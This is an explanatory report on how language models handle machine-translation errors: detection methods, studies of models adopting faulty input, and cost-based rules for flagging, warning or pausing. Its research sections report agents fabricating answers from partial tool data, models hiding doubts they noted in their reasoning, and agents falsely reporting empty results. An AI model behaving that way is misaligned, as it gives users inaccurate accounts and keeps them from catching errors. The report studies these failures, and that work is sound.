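Wang and colleagues added explanations and examples to the prompt and replaced the labels "major" and "minor" with a severity score from 1 to 5. They then discarded errors scored 1 or 2, counted 3 as minor, and counted 4 and 5 as major. This left about 1.4 errors per passage, 0.4 of them major, both close to the human figures. The match with human quality scores improved only slightly. A model given a translation can use a similar cut-off to avoid flagging trivial errors, as long as it doesn't give a wrong name a low severity score because the sentence still reads well.

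The examples in the prompt also affected what the model found. GPT-4o reported no omissions until the researchers included an example of one.

A model that correctly finds an error can still make the translation worse by trying to fix it. Padmanabhan (2025), in *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?*, tested two methods of correction on 6,000 translations from English. In the first, a model replaced only the words marked as wrong, and the average COMET score fell by 0.011. In the second, several models translated each text again and Padmanabhan kept the version with the highest COMETKiwi score, which in nearly half the cases was the original translation. This method raised the average COMET score by 0.020, but the gain may be partly circular, since COMET and COMETKiwi were trained on the same human scores and nobody checked the new translations by hand. A model given both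 a translation and its source should therefore show the suspect wording alongside its proposed correction, so that someone can undo a bad one.

### Matching names, numbers and acronyms

Some errors are easier to catch by comparing particular items than by judging the whole translation. A program, or a model that follows a fixed procedure, can extract the same kinds of items from both texts and look for any that have no match in the other.

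**Numbers** are the simplest to check. The program finds every figure and date in both texts, converts them to a common format and compares them. It has to compare units too, because digits alone would miss the error in the Danish question where 200 acres became 200 hectares. It also has to treat 1,00,000 and 100,000 as the same number and accept correct conversions, such as miles to kilometres.

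Checking **names** requires more knowledge. If both languages use the same alphabet, similar spelling is often enough to match them. Otherwise the program can convert one script to the other or look the name up in a database such as Wikidata. A name that appears only in the translation may be a substitution or an invention, like the Chinese shopping site Tmall in the sentence about a Sky box. If a name appears only in the source, the translator may have turned it into an ordinary word. Two source names with the same translation, as when Jane and Joan both became Joana, suggest that the translator merged two people.

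**Acronyms** need a closer look if the translation uses neither the original letters nor an established equivalent, as with the Romanian COD for DCO. If the translation spells out an acronym, the program should compare that explanation with the source's. This would catch the CPAP machine described as treating blood pressure.

An unmatched item may not be an error. A translator may replace a repeated name with "he", and comparing spellings would not match *Il giovane Holden* with its English title, *The Catcher in the Rye*. The method also misses any error that leaves all the items in place. In one translation, GPT-3.5 described the hackers who had attacked a propaganda site as the people behind it, but kept the hackers' name intact. Catching this kind of error requires comparing the meanings of the two sentences.

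### Translating the translation back

Back-translation lets people check a translation into a language they can't read. They translate the result back into their own language and see whether the meaning has changed.

Translating a sentence back into its original language can reveal an error. In a 2017 traffic stop, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* usually means to look for something, so the trooper had asked for permission to look for the car rather than search it. Translated back into English, the question came out as "Can I find the car?" In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court excluded the evidence from the search.

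In this case, translating the Spanish back into English exposed the error, but it might easily have hidden it. *Buscar* is also the word on the search button of Spanish websites, and another translation system could reasonably have translated it as "search". The trooper would then have seen the original question again and concluded that the Spanish was fine.

Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. *Registrar* is a suitable verb for searching a car, but it also means "to register". If "¿Puedo registrar el auto?" came back as "Can I register the car?", the trooper might have rejected a correct question. The Weather Service's correct Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" received a low score for a similar reason.

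If a back-translation differs from the source, the change could have happened in either translation step. Using a different system to translate back makes it less likely that the same mistake will occur in both directions and cancel out. A model that reads both languages well can compare the source and the translation directly, which removes one source of error. For a model given translated text, back-translation is most useful for showing a problem to a user who reads only one of the languages.

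### Asking both texts the same questions

Differences in wording can make whole sentences hard to compare. *AskQE* (2025), by Ki, Duh and Carpuat, instead compares answers to specific questions. A language model writes questions about the source sentence, answers them once from the source and once from a back-translation, and checks whether the answers agree. On biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors, its results matched human ratings better than those of the other quality estimation methods tested.

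Comparing answers drawn from the source and the translation should work well for texts like the Albanian hospital instructions that left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate". The answer to "Whose heart rate does the leaflet describe?" is the baby's in the English and appears to be the mother's in the Albanian. The differing answers also show the user why the error matters, which a score of 0.6 does not.

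The method can find only errors that its questions cover. Questions written from the source are unlikely to expose additions, because nobody reading "I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" would think to ask about Tmall, which appears only in the Chinese translation. A model can catch such additions by also writing questions from the translation, such as "Where did the speaker buy the box?", which can be answered from the Chinese but not from the English. Back-translation can introduce problems of its own, so a model that can read the translation directly should answer the questions from that.

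### Which check to use

The table combines the evidence above with some judgement, since no single study compares all these methods on the same errors.

| Check | Use it for | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers, names and acronyms | Wrong figures and units, substituted names, scrambled acronyms | Lost negations, swapped roles, changed conditions | Very low for numbers; names may need a lookup |
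| QE score | Finding the weakest passages in a large collection | One wrong name in a fluent passage | Low: one run of a fairly small model |
| Language model lists errors from both texts | Changed meaning, wrong speaker, wrong expansion of an acronym | Omissions, unless the prompt asks about them | Moderate: one model call per passage |
| Back-translation | Showing a change to someone who can't read the translation | Errors that reverse themselves on the way back | Moderate: another translation and a comparison |
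| Questions put to both texts | A dose, date or person on which a decision depends | Anything that no question covers | Higher: several model calls per passage |

A model can check the whole translation with methods that need little computation and save the more demanding ones for passages that affect its answer. If a user asks when to give a child a medicine, for instance, the model should compare every number in the dosing instructions with the source and check that questions about the dose and timing have the same answers in both texts. It doesn't need to do the same for directions to the car park.

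The choice of check also depends on the language. A model that reads Somali poorly may list errors that aren't there and miss real ones, whichever prompt it uses. Comparing the numbers in the source and the translation still works in that case, as does comparing names if both texts use the same alphabet.

### Keeping the source available

All these checks require the original text, but many cascades discard it after the first step. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of keeping it. The paper's standard cascade translates a question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. Its last step receives only the English answer. In the alternative, the last step also receives the original question, its English translation and the English reasoning, and is allowed to correct the answer as well as translate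 it.

One example involves the same ambiguous word as the Albanian hospital leaflet. The question, in Malay, is what people usually eat first when they break their fast during Ramadan, and the English answer is "Dates". The standard chain translated the answer as *tarikh*, a date on the calendar. When the last step was given the original question, it produced *kurma*, the fruit.

The researchers used GPT-5.4-mini to classify the English translations that each model produced in the first step.

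| Result of the first translation | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 65.1% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Broken format, or missing or untranslated text | 20.8% | 23.3% | 16.1% |
| Changed action, negation, condition or quantity | 7.5% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Invented content, or an answer instead of a translation | 4.7% | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Mistranslated cultural term | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
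| Entity substitution | 0.9% | 2.9% | 4.6% |

Meaning drift was about four to nine times as common as entity substitution, depending on the translation model, so a system that only matched names would miss most of the errors that changed the meaning of these questions. The translation models are small or fairly old, and a language model classified the errors, so the shares are a rough guide to the mix of errors and may not hold for current translators.

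The researchers then compared the two chains on ten sets of questions with each of the three models, covering 285 languages in total. The chain with more context did significantly better in 18 of the 30 combinations, and 10 showed no significant difference. It did significantly worse in the other two, where GPT-4o-mini lost 3.7 percentage points on Global-PIQA, a multiple-choice test of practical common sense, and Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points on arithmetic problems. Mazumder and colleagues suggest that extra material can mislead the last step when the answer is short and needs no further context.

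The open-ended questions isolate the effect of context more clearly than the multiple-choice and arithmetic ones. For multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, the standard chain stopped at the English answer, since a letter or a number needs no translation. The other chain ran an additional step, so its gains and losses there may come partly from having a second try. Both chains ran a final step on the open-ended questions, where the added context helped significantly in 9 of 12 combinations and never did significant harm. In a sample of 300 pairs of open-ended answers, GPT-5.4-mini preferred the answer written with more context in 36% of cases and the standard one in 16%, and called the rest a tie.

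Most of the benefit came from including the original question. In five of eight comparisons on open-ended questions, the last step did better with only the original question and the English answer than with all the material. Adding only the English reasoning helped little and sometimes made the answers worse, perhaps because reasoning based on a mistranslation repeats the mistake.

A system that passes translated text to a language model should therefore store the source with each passage, in a form that lets the model find the matching sentence. It has less reason to pass along every intermediate note. In the study, the reasoning step received only English, and the last step had to fix any errors. A model that has the source can check a doubtful name or figure before using it in an answer.

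## What models do when nobody asks them to check

In the detection tests described so far, researchers told the model to look for errors. Chopra and colleagues began their short instruction with "You are a precise translation evaluator" and allowed only two answers, ERR for a major error and NOT for anything else. The prompt identified the text as a translation, included the source and set no other task. By contrast, someone who pastes in a translated hurricane message and asks for a summary hasn't asked for an error check and may not mention that the message was translated.

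Suppose the message contains "cyclonic dizziness", Facebook's mistranslation of the Spanish for "storm surge". The model can do one of four things:

- *Adopt the error.* The summary tells readers to expect dizziness. Leaving the phrase out has much the same effect, since readers still get no warning of the surge.
- *Repair it silently.* The summary warns of a storm surge and doesn't mention the odd phrase.
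- *Flag it.* The summary warns of a probable storm surge and adds that the translation reads "cyclonic dizziness".
- *Decline.* The model replies that it can't summarise the message reliably and asks for the Spanish.

In this example a silent repair gives readers the right warning, but they can't tell that part of the summary is the model's guess. This matters more when the guess is less certain. If "ibuprofen" has become "anti-tank missile" in a hospital leaflet, a model explaining the leaflet to a family might write "paracetamol", another common painkiller. That sentence would look as reliable as the rest, so the family would have no reason to ring the hospital. Even if nine in ten of a model's repairs are right, the other one could mislead a reader in the same way.

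Silent repair can hide errors from researchers too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* screened translated arithmetic problems by looking for ones that models got wrong. This method missed the problem that had "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday", because most models worked out the intended day and answered correctly. The researchers found the error only by reading the question.

### Wrong translations and wrong answers

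The most direct evidence of adoption comes from translated exam questions. Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much accuracy their eight models lost on mistranslated questions with a formula of this form:

P(correct) = σ(a × T + b × S + c × E + C).

T is 1 if an automatic checker marked an error in the translation, S is 1 if the English question itself had a fault, and E is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ turns the total into a probability. The researchers estimated a, b and c from 4,993 answers.

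Across all questions, accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation contained an error, depending on which language model marked the errors. On questions that the models had solved in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower. When xCOMET marked the errors instead, the drop across all questions was 4.6 points, with an uncertainty range that reached zero.

A 7-point drop means that about seven more of every 100 mistranslated questions went wrong than the formula would otherwise predict. For the rest, the error may have been harmless, the model may have repaired it, or the model might have failed anyway. Many of the errors were probably harmless, since GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers.

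The analysis is correlational. Comparing each model's answers to the same question in two languages removes much, but not all, of the difference in difficulty. A dense passage may be hard both to translate and to understand in Danish, which would lower accuracy even if the model never adopted an error.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* comes closer to an experiment, because its researchers changed the questions and tested the same models again. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate it, then repeated the process or reworded the question until models could solve it. This procedure implies that most strong models failed the question in which "every second glass" had become "each additional glass" in German. Another German translation omitted the word "not", so the question became how many girls *were* in the girl scouts. In a third,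 an orange cost "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of "5 less".

With the corrected questions, GPT-5's German score rose from 93.6% to 99.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.6% to 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 94.0% to 99.6%. Each model gained about 15 correct answers on the 250-question test.

Not all of that gain comes from better translation. The researchers also reworded 22 of the English questions, and the same three models gained between 0.8 and 2 points in English. The procedure also made some improvement inevitable, because it selected questions that models had failed and kept changing them until models passed. Scoring mistakes can also look like language difficulties. Fixing a program that misread French number formats raised GPT-5's French score from 80% to 90% before anyone corrected a question.

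In the glass question, the cause is clear from the wording. The buyer's 16 glasses cost $64 in the English version and $50 in the German.

Neither study measured whether models flag errors. In the arithmetic test, the scoring program extracted only a number from each reply, so $50 was marked wrong even if the model had added that the German looked mistranslated. No research paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often models flag a mistranslation while doing another task. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of faulty input.

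### A broken calculator and altered documents

Two studies from 2024 found that models often trust faulty input, though the models they tested are now old. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with answers from a deliberately broken calculator. If the right answer was 25, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it, and they scored far lower than they had without a calculator. GPT-3.5 got only 46% of the problems right even when it reasoned before answering. Models were more likely to reject a wrong number if more of its characters differed from the right one.

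*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested something closer to an entity substitution. It gave models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, names and places, each with a document in which the answer had been altered. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer for 61% of the questions it had answered correctly without the document. For Claude Opus, the figure was 31%.

Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. One document gave a man's birthplace as Sevastopol instead of Simferopol, another city in Crimea, and GPT-4o answered Sevastopol. When the document had "Simpsonsopolis" instead, GPT-4o correctly answered Simferopol, which it had not known without the document. It seems to have corrected the error silently, although the study scored only the answers, not any comments around them.

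If translated text has the same effect, models will mostly adopt the substitutions that are hardest for a reader to notice.

### Questions with false or missing premises

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 mathematics problems with planted errors. Some problems contained two contradictory conditions, and others came with a partly worked solution that had a mistake in it. Without being told to look for flaws, the models pointed them out 26% of the time on average. They did best on direct contradictions and worst when asked to continue a faulty solution, and they noticed fewer flaws in harder problems. DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

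In one example, a math problem says that Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother used half, and a skein has 364 yards. The researchers had added a contradictory statement that Mariah used 182 yards, which is half a skein. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went over the contradiction several times and wrote that "maybe the problem is translated incorrectly, or there is a misprint". It then answered 364 yards without mentioning any of this to the user. Without the added statement, the answer is 273 yards.

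DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the right kind of explanation, but its final answer accepted the text as given. A user would see only that acceptance, and a score based only on the final answer would record the same.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested newer models on recommendation requests that the supplied data about users and products could not support. For example, one user wanted a book with type larger than 12 points, but the data didn't include type sizes. Across 4,623 such requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out the problem 60.0% of the time, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. The small, older Llama-3.1-8B did so 19.1% of the time. Models did worst on requests that left out information needed for a definite answer.

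When a model detected a problem, it usually explained the cause well. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 out of 1 for these explanations, so the main weakness was failing to detect or mention problems.

These rates are higher than those in the mathematics study, but the tasks differ too much for this to show that models have improved. The model in the recommendation test also had the evidence against each request, which is more like having the source text than having only the translation.

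### Agents that receive bad data

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database, a search service or a translation service, and reading the results. A translation service rarely returns an error message when it gets a name wrong, so the agent receives what looks like a successful result.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, across 1,920 runs. In some runs a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a believable but wrong result, with a number changed by 20 to 60% or an item missing from a list. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time and wrong results 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable runs where nothing was wrong.

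This last figure makes 58.8% much less impressive, because if one result in 20 were wrong, agents with these rates would be right only about one time in ten when they reported a problem. Kraishan judged detection from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents the same 30 tasks, planted faults in the tools, and sorted the final answers from 2,100 such runs into correct, made up and honestly reported as unavailable. The results varied greatly with the type of fault. When the computer refused access to a file, agents reported the failure 78.1% of the time and gave a made-up answer 15.3% of the time. When a tool returned only part of the data, they reported a failure 22.2% of the time and gave a false answer 38.3% of the time. One agent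 added up only half the rows and gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues call it *silent ingestion* when an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and builds its answer on it. A translation that drops a sentence creates the same risk. If the translation keeps "Yellow Zone: I do not feel good" but omits the instruction to take rescue medicines, the model receives partial data that looks complete.

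Reasoning seems to help, but not reliably. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, false answers on partial data rose from 38% to 52%. However, Kraishan found that model versions built for longer reasoning noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions. The gap was clearest in Qwen, one of the three model families, so it may not hold generally.

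When a search fails, agents can also wrongly report that there is nothing to find. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on live data services, where an unsuitable search term can return an empty list with no error message. Agents retried with a different term in only 11 of the 94 runs that ended on an empty list, and none of those retries found anything. After silent failures, agents falsely reported that there was nothing to find in 41% of cases, and in 28% they didn't hedge at all. A shopping assistant that searches with a mistranslated product name could likewise tell a customer that the shop doesn't stock the product.

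In another set of shopping tests, *RITE* (2026), silent errors did the most damage when they changed a product's category, for example to a neighbouring one, and when they came early in the task. Errors from upstream translation are already in the text when the model starts.

### Does asking help?

Four of these studies also tested an instruction or a warning. The table compares results with and without it.

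| Study | Result measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of 15 models | Planted flaw pointed out | 26% | 66% |
| Same study, GPT-4.1 | Planted flaw pointed out | 28% | 73% |
| Same study, o4-mini | Planted flaw pointed out | 4% | 74% |
| *Tools Fail*, GPT-3.5 | Right answer despite a broken calculator | 46% | 81% |
| Same study, GPT-4 | Right answer despite a broken calculator | 86% | 89% |
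| Kraishan, two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong tool result treated as a problem | 61% | 60% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, four agents | False answer from partial data (lower is better) | 38% | 40% |

The instructions that worked identified a particular input that might contain errors. Li and colleagues told models to check the problem's premises for errors. In the calculator study, researchers warned the model that the tool could give incorrect answers and asked it to verify them. In both studies, the model could find the error without outside information, either by examining the problem or by redoing the calculation.

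Kraishan's more general instruction told agents to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The agents were also in the middle of longer tasks. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. This reduced false answers after explicit errors, but an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table doesn't identify its answer as invented.

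For translated text, these results suggest that asking a model to check will help most with errors that can be detected from the translation alone, such as 200 acres that later become 200 hectares. It should help much less with a plausible error, such as almonds at $10 a kilogram instead of $10 a pound, unless the model also has the source text.

The 40-point gap in the mathematics study is the best available estimate of how much models can notice but don't mention unasked. But every problem given with the instruction to check was flawed, so the study can't show how many false alarms the instruction would cause on correct problems. In the calculator study, smaller models that only had to accept or reject each result also began to reject many correct results when they received warnings.

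Adding another model to check the answer may not solve the problem either. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervise the agents, along with code that compared their answers with the tools' output. False answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% across all faults, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data, because the wrong totals matched the rows that the agents had received. A checker that compares a summary with the English translation will likewise miss errors that the summary repeats from the translation, such as naming the wrong man.

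### Why models let errors through

Li and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. Most training problems have sound premises, and developers reward complete, helpful answers, so a model gets little practice objecting to questions. This would explain why DeepSeek-R1 raised the possibility of a mistranslation in its reasoning but not in its answer. It would also fit o4-mini's jump from 4% to 74%, which is hard to explain if the model couldn't detect the flaws. But the researchers did not test this conjecture by training a model differently.

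Trust in supplied text is another likely cause, and that trust is usually justified. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered only 9% of questions about recent news correctly on its own, but 97% with the correct article. A model that doubted everything unfamiliar would be useless for such questions. But models can use good documents without accepting more errors. GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed a correct document about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, although GPT-4o adopted false answers from documents about twice as often as Claude Opus. The prompt's wording also had an effect, as GPT-4 relied less on the document when told it could use its own reasonable judgement than when told to adhere to the document strictly.

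A model may also have no cue that the text is a translation. Agents reacted to explicit errors far more often than to wrong values, and a mistranslated news report contains no error message. A label such as "machine-translated from Burmese" might act as a cue, like the warning about the calculator. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with an ordinary task such as writing a summary.

Models may also be worse at judging text in some languages than at writing it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test mainly of grammar, found that models tend to accept faulty sentences by default, particularly those with mistakes that native speakers often make. Such mistakes are common in training text, so they look normal. Common mistranslations could look normal for the same reason in languages where much of the web is machine-translated, though the test didn't cover this.

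Reading a model's reasoning should help tell some of these causes apart. If the reasoning mentions an error that the answer leaves out, the model noticed the problem and needs to learn to report it. If the reasoning shows no doubt, the model probably trusted the text or lacked the knowledge to question it. It then needs a label saying the text is machine-translated, the source text or better knowledge of the language.

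## Deciding whether to proceed, warn, ask or stop

A model that suspects a mistranslation still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a tenant pastes in the English translation of a letter from a German landlord and asks for a summary. One sentence reads "You must not repair the boiler." The landlord may have written *müssen nicht* ("don't have to"). The model has six options, roughly in order of cost:

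1. *Proceed silently.* The summary tells the tenant not to repair the boiler.
2. *Add a short note.* The summary gives the same instruction and mentions that "must not" may be a mistranslation of "don't have to".
3. *Give both readings.* The tenant learns that the landlord has either forbidden the repair or left it optional.
4. *Retranslate or look up the doubtful term.* If the model has the German, it can check the verb or run the sentence through a second translation system.
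5. *Ask the user.* The model asks the tenant for the German sentence.
6. *Hold back an action.* If the model is an agent that was about to cancel the plumber, it leaves the booking alone until somebody answers.

A model with the right tools should often try a look-up before it writes a note. A look-up takes a few seconds, and if it settles the question, the tenant has nothing extra to read.

### When a flag is worth its cost

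A simple rule covers the choice between the first two options. The model should flag a passage if

p × H × a > c,

where p is the probability of an error that matters to the task, H is the harm such an error would do, a is the share of that harm that a flag would avert, and c is the cost of the flag. The share is less than 1 because some readers will skip the note and others will have no way to check.

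The unit can be the bother of reading one unnecessary note, so that c is 1. A harm of 1,000 is then as bad as a thousand unnecessary notes. Take two passages that each have a 5% chance of containing an error that matters, and suppose that a flag would avert 60% of the harm:

- In a hospital leaflet, the doubtful word is part of a dose, and the harm is 1,000. The flag is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 30, so the model should flag.
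- In a restaurant review, the doubtful word is the name of a dish, and the harm is 10. The flag is worth 0.05 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the model should proceed.

All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the harm of a wrong dish in unnecessary notes.

Models are bad at estimating the probability of a translation error, but the rule can still lead to the right decision. Dividing both sides by H × a shows that a flag is worthwhile if p is above c / (H × a), which is 1 in 600 for the dose and 1 in 6 for the dish. The model could have overestimated the probability of an error in the dose almost thirtyfold and still be right to flag it, so a rough idea of the harm is often enough to decide.

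The same reasoning can compare all six options. Each leaves an expected loss of

p × H × (1 − a) + c,

and the best option has the smallest loss. The table keeps the 5% probability and uses invented values for the rest.

| Option | Share of harm averted | Cost | Loss if harm is 10 | Loss if harm is 1,000 | Loss if harm is 10,000 | Loss if harm is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed silently | 0% | 0 | **0.5** | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
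| Short note | 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 21 | 201 | 2,001 |
| Both readings | 70% | 2 | 2.2 | 17 | 152 | 1,502 |
| Look-up | 80% | 3 | 3.1 | **13** | 103 | 1,003 |
| Ask the user | 90% | 10 | 10.1 | 15 | **60** | 510 |
| Hold back the action | 95% | 40 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 65 | **290** |

With these values, a short note is best when the harm is between about 33 and 200. If the harm is larger and the model has nothing to look up and nobody to ask, giving both readings is a good fallback.

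### When the error cannot change the answer

The probability in the rule is smaller than the probability that the translation is wrong. It is the product of two others:

p = P(error) × P(the error changes the answer, if there is one).

If a tenant asks only when the rent is due, a translation error about the boiler can't change the answer, so flagging it has no value even if the model is certain that the sentence is wrong.

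If the tenant then asks whether to call a plumber, the model should raise the doubt about the translation that it had not mentioned. It should raise the doubt earlier if it is writing a summary for a shared file, because it can't predict how later readers will use the file.

An irrelevant error still counts as evidence about the rest of the letter, including the date on which the rent is due.

### When waiting is dangerous

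So far the only cost of a flag has been the reader's attention. In an emergency, a flag can also make people hesitate over a correct instruction. If a share h of readers hesitate, and hesitating does harm D when the instruction was right, the cost of the flag becomes

c + (1 − p) × h × D.

Suppose a translated message tells residents to leave at once by the north road, and the model estimates a 5% chance that the translator named the wrong road. Taking the wrong road does harm of 1,000, so a flag that averts 60% of that harm prevents an expected harm of 30, as before. A vague warning that the message "may be mistranslated" might lead one resident in ten to stay at home and check. If staying does harm of 500 when the road is right, the warning does expected harm of 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 500 = 48.5, which is more than it prevents. A note that repeats the order to leave and questions only the road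 might make one resident in a hundred stay. Its expected harm would be only 5.75, so the model should give it.

When the model doubts whether a translated warning tells people to leave, it should compare the harm each possible mistake could do. Leaving unnecessarily because of a flood warning usually means a night away from home, but staying through a flood can be fatal, so the model should put the instruction to leave first and mention the doubt after it. Leaving isn't always safer, though. After a chemical leak, officials often tell people to stay indoors with the windows shut. If the model can't tell what kind of danger the message describes, it should say so at once and direct the reader to the emergency services' own channel.

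### When an agent is about to send, pay or report

German invoices use a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals. If a translation leaves "1.250 €" unchanged, an agent working in English may pay €1.25 instead of €1,250. The supplier will complain, and the agent can pay the rest. If software drops the comma from "12,50 €", the agent may pay €1,250 for a bill of €12.50, and getting the money back depends on the supplier. An agent should therefore stop at a much lower level of doubt when it might overpay than when it might underpay.

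An agent that holds back one step rarely has to stop the whole task. For example, it can enter an invoice, prepare the payment and ask a person to confirm the amount. It can also save a doubtful email as a draft and send the others.

Reporting a person deserves the most caution because a translation error can harm someone else, such as the Palestinian worker arrested over a mistranslated "good morning", and that person may have no chance to object. An agent that screens posts shouldn't report anyone based on one translated sentence if it can obtain the original. If delay could be dangerous, for example because the sentence appears to describe a child being hurt, the agent should immediately pass the case to a person who can have the original read, with the original text attached and the doubtful words marked.

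### When nobody is there to ask

A news service might run a model over 10,000 translated reports a night, when no editor is awake to answer questions. If the model notes a suspected translation error in the text of a summary, readers may never see the note, because the next program extracts only the headline.

If people look at only one flagged report in 20, the share of harm that a flag averts falls from 60% to 3%. For an error that would do harm of 1,000, a flag then averts an expected 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.03 = 1.5, which barely outweighs the burden of flagging. Keeping the report out of the automatic steps until an editor has seen it would protect readers much better.

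Editors can't review everything, either. The 90 justified flags and 495 false alarms calculated earlier for 10,000 passages would leave them with 585 flagged reports in the morning. If they have time for only 100, the model should sort the reports by p × H, the probability of an error times its harm, rather than by probability alone. A 5% chance of having announced the wrong person's death, with a harm of 1,000, scores 50, while a 90% chance of a misspelled street, with a harm of 10, scores 9.

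The system's builders have to make these choices in advance, including what to do with reports that no editor reaches. Deleting doubtful passages is a poor default because it would remove the storm-surge warning from the hurricane message.

### When the user wants the text as given

A lawyer may ask for a summary of a translated statement exactly as it stands, perhaps because the court has that version on file. If the translation contains "attack them", the summary should include it, even if the model is nearly sure that the witness said "good morning". Correcting the phrase would misrepresent the translation the lawyer asked about.

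The model can still add one sentence about the phrase outside the summary. This keeps the summary faithful and tells the lawyer something that might decide the case. If the lawyer has asked for no comments, for instance because a program will read the output, the model should leave out minor doubts but report one this serious through any separate channel it has, such as a log or a covering message.

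Some users who ask for a faithful summary want it to be faithful to what the witness said. The words "as given" suggest that the lawyer wants a summary of the translation as it stands, but if the request is unclear and the two summaries would differ, asking the lawyer which one to write takes little time.

### When a surprising claim may be true

If a model warns that a surprising but true claim, such as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, may be a translation error, readers may dismiss real news.

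If a model can't identify a phrase that the translator could have misread, it should attribute the claim to the report and search for other coverage if it has the tools. It may find reasons to think the report is false, but these cast doubt on the reporter, and calling them a translation problem would lead the user to check the translation instead of the reporting.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

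Both companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's main document for Claude is *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to volunteer relevant information by default, which favours flagging translation errors. But Anthropic also counts needless caveats among the failures of an over-cautious model, and that is a reason to say nothing about the dish in the restaurant review.

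Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude carries out a long task alone. It suggests that Claude find a way to put a question to somebody, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse, and keep working in the meantime. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, since pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. Following this advice with the German invoice, Claude would prepare the payment and ask before sending it.

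OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the Spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

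The part of OpenAI's Model Spec closest to the translation problem covers context, including files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) says a model should weigh how useful this material is against risks such as misinterpretation. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

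*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new edition of the spec with the previous one. If a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to cover every reading where possible, and to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. This supports giving the lawyer the requested summary, with a separate note.

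The revision also changed the rank of the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, and Mowshowitz notes that users can now explicitly override it. A user could therefore tell an agent to send all translated replies without checking back, and that instruction would override the Spec's default of caution about side effects.

In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, which is close to asking whether a flag would avert any harm. It also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Hedging a correct answer is therefore a drawback in this ranking, as it is in the rule above. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported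 premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

These principles leave a good deal open for a model that reads a mistranslation:

- **The source of the fault.** The 2025 edition distinguished errors in carrying out a task, such as giving a wrong dose, from misunderstandings of what the user wants, including those caused by malicious instructions hidden in a website. The new edition lists manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions. A faulty translation fits none of these well, since nobody is manipulating the model and the mistake happened before the model received the text.
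- **The level of doubt.** An agent that notices changed bank details has a clear reason to ask. An agent with a 5% doubt about one digit in a translated invoice has a weaker one. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the bank example is open to the same criticism.
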